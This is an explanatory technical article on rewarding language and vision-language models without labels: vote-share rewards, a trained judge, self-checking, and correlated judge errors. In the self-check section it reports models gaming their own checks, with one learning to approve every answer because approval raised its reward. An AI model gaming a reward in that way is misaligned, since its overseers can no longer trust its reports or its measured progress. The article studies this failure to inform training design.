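Many questions have no program or proof that could settle them, such as what animal a photograph shows. In November 2026, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki published a method that adds a trained judge to the vote for vision-language models. The judge is the same model with a small set of extra weights. It sees the image, the question and a proposed answer $a$, and its score is

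$$s(a) = \log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

where the probabilities are those of "yes" and "no" as its first word. The reward is a softmax over this score plus a weighted log vote share:

$$r_a = \frac{\exp\big(s(a) + w \log f_a\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(s(b) + w \log f_b\big)} = \frac{e^{s(a)} f_a^{\,w}}{\sum_b e^{s(b)} f_b^{\,w}}$$

The second form shows that the reward multiplies the judge's odds by a power of the vote share. If the judge gives every answer the same score, the reward is the log-share softmax with sharpening exponent $w$.

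A rare answer $a$ earns more than a common answer $b$ when $e^{s(a)} f_a^{\,w} > e^{s(b)} f_b^{\,w}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$s(a) - s(b) > w \log \frac{f_b}{f_a}$$

For one photograph of a hummingbird, 21 of 32 samples said "bird" and four said "hummingbird". With $w = 1$, "hummingbird" wins only if the judge's odds for it are more than 5.25 times its odds for "bird". The required ratio rises to about 8 with $w = 1.25$. With $w = 30$ it has 22 digits, so the vote alone determines the answer.

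### Recognition results with and without the judge

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki trained two models on 500 unlabelled images from each of six collections and tested them on other images. The images differ from ordinary photographs or are unusually hard, and the models had to name the main object without a list of options. The frequency reward in the table comes from Singh and colleagues, whose added entropy term has no effect.

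| Images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: untrained | Frequency reward | Judge and vote | InternVL3.5-8B: untrained | Frequency reward | Judge and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 26.2% | 16.2% | 36.9% | 11.3% | 7.3% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 40.4% | 30.0% | 58.6% | 27.8% | 11.8% | 37.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 44.6% | 35.2% | 52.9% | 30.5% | 21.9% | 36.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.5% | 39.3% | 55.1% | 34.4% | 26.5% | 39.1% |
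| DomainNet clipart | 74.3% | 71.2% | 83.4% | 57.9% | 54.9% | 69.7% |
| DomainNet painting | 67.3% | 68.5% | 78.0% | 52.5% | 48.9% | 67.0% |

Rewarding agreement alone lowered accuracy on five of six collections for Qwen and on all six for InternVL. It also removed correct answers from the samples. For Qwen on ImageNet-A, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among 32 samples fell from 61.5% to 36.6%. The hard majority reward did better than the softer frequency reward in ten of twelve comparisons, though it too usually fell below the untrained model.

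Many of the reinforced errors were words such as "bird", which are true but too general for the scoring rule. Broad words suit many images, so they easily win the vote. Part of the judge's advantage may come from having learned how specific an answer should be.

With the judge, both models improved on all six collections. They also beat every competing method on eight benchmarks of questions about images, including four not used to train the judge. When Esmaeilkhani and Latecki shuffled the judge's scores among the answers to each question, Qwen's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell to 35.2%, so the gains depend on which answers the judge prefers.

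### The labels behind the judge

The judge needs labelled data from similar tasks. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki used 32,000 labelled ImageNet photographs for recognition and 15 public training sets for questions about images. They also used labelled data to choose $w$. The vote rewards used no labels, so part of the gap between the methods comes from the labels.

A fairer comparison trains the model directly on the same labelled data. Qwen trained this way scored 50.3% on ImageNet-R, 50.8% on ImageNet-V2 and 52.4% on ImageNet-Sketch. Training with the judge's reward scored 8.3, 2.1 and 2.7 points higher, so the labels alone account for much of the improvement on all three. On a benchmark of book covers, direct training scored slightly higher, at 75.4% against 74.0%.

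The judge can also choose among the untrained model's samples. For recognition, this was as good as training with the judge's reward (61.0% for both with Qwen, and 45.1% against 43.8% with InternVL). Training still avoids drawing 32 samples and running the judge for every new image. On questions about images, training added 5.2 points for Qwen and 2.6 for InternVL. About 15% of the book-cover questions were answered correctly after training even though none of the original 32 samples was correct.

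### Models that check their own answers

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. In the Countdown puzzle, for example, a model has to search for an expression that combines given numbers to equal a target, but checking the expression takes only arithmetic. He et al. trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 such puzzles and rewarded each expression that the model itself judged correct.

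Self-checking reached clearly higher accuracy than rewarding low entropy. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200 as the model produced answers that wrongly passed its own check, but then recovered and stayed above 50%. True accuracy kept rising. He and colleagues take this as early evidence that self-checking can avoid the collapse seen with votes. However, they did not run majority voting on this task. A few lines of code can also check a Countdown answer perfectly, so the experiment doesn't show how self-checking performs where no such program exists.

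The result also depended on the checking prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of the two prompts, which told it to reject missing or malformed answers at once and not to solve the puzzle itself. A version already trained to follow instructions improved with both, from above 60% to above 80%.

Small models check their own work poorly on harder mathematics. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base had a checking accuracy of 55.8% on MATH-500 and 11.7% on AIME. They trained the model to check answers by treating the majority answer as correct and the least frequent answer as wrong. A question then counted in training only if most checks approved its majority answer. Checking accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 81.2%, and average single-sample accuracy was 3.8 points higher than with TTRL. Without the filter, it was still 1.5 points higher,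 so other changes to the training contributed too. The trained checker still approved about half of the wrong samples.

Self-checks can fail in two opposite ways. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a model that learned to approve everything, because approving more answers raises the reward just as solving more problems does. The model's score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points in 400 steps. Pan and colleagues found that the checker in a comparison method came to reject nearly everything. They avoided this by training on equal numbers of majority and minority answers.

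### Costs and shared errors

The checks differ in what they need and how they fail:

| Check | Requirement | Extra cost in training | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | A verifier that writes working code | 61% more tokens and 26% more time for 64 samples | The program repeats the sample's answer |
| Formal proof | A question that Lean can express | One proof attempt per group | A correct answer remains unproved |
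| Trained judge | Labelled examples from similar tasks | 4% to 9% more time, plus training the judge | The judge makes the model's mistakes |
| Self-check | A model that can follow checking instructions | A further response for each checked sample | The model approves or rejects everything |

Code checks can save more tokens than they use. With 16 samples per question, T³RL scored 20.0% on AIME, compared with 15.8% for TTRL with 64 samples, and used 60% fewer tokens.

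A learned judge provides outside evidence only to the extent that its errors differ from the model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one. In training, such errors are in the same direction on many questions. Wilson and colleagues found that a learned reward model's update fell measurably short of the gold update.

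Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, their votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families were worth about two, and that the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel. A vote among judges thus has the same weakness as a vote among samples.

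Occasional true labels can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty checker with a perfect one. When the faulty checker alone would only have slowed or capped learning, using the perfect checker on one step in ten repaired most of the loss. When the faulty checker alone would have caused a collapse, they had to use the perfect one on every second step. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not at random.

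### The remaining role of vote share

When a check is fast and almost always right, it can determine the reward alone. Vote share remains useful when the check is slow or unreliable.

When the check is noisy, vote share can serve as a prior weight, a starting estimate that the check then revises. Removing vote share from the judge's reward ($w = 0$) lowered Qwen's accuracy by 2.1 to 7.5 points on the four benchmarks tested. Giving it too much weight was worse on all three benchmarks that allow a comparison. With $w = 30$, accuracy on the book covers fell from 74.3% to 57.0%.

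When a check takes a lot of computation, the vote can be used to choose which answer to test, as in JURY-RL, but a correct minority answer then never gets a proof attempt. Vote share is less useful when it filters questions without any outside check. When Pan and colleagues dropped questions with a low majority share, the remaining majority answers were at first more accurate than under TTRL. The advantage disappeared as the samples came to agree, because wrong answers then passed the filter too.

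A third option is to add a small vote term to the checked reward, to separate samples that the check scores the same. But standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so when the check rejects every sample in a group, even a small vote term has the effect of a full-sized vote reward. It is safer to add the term after the division.
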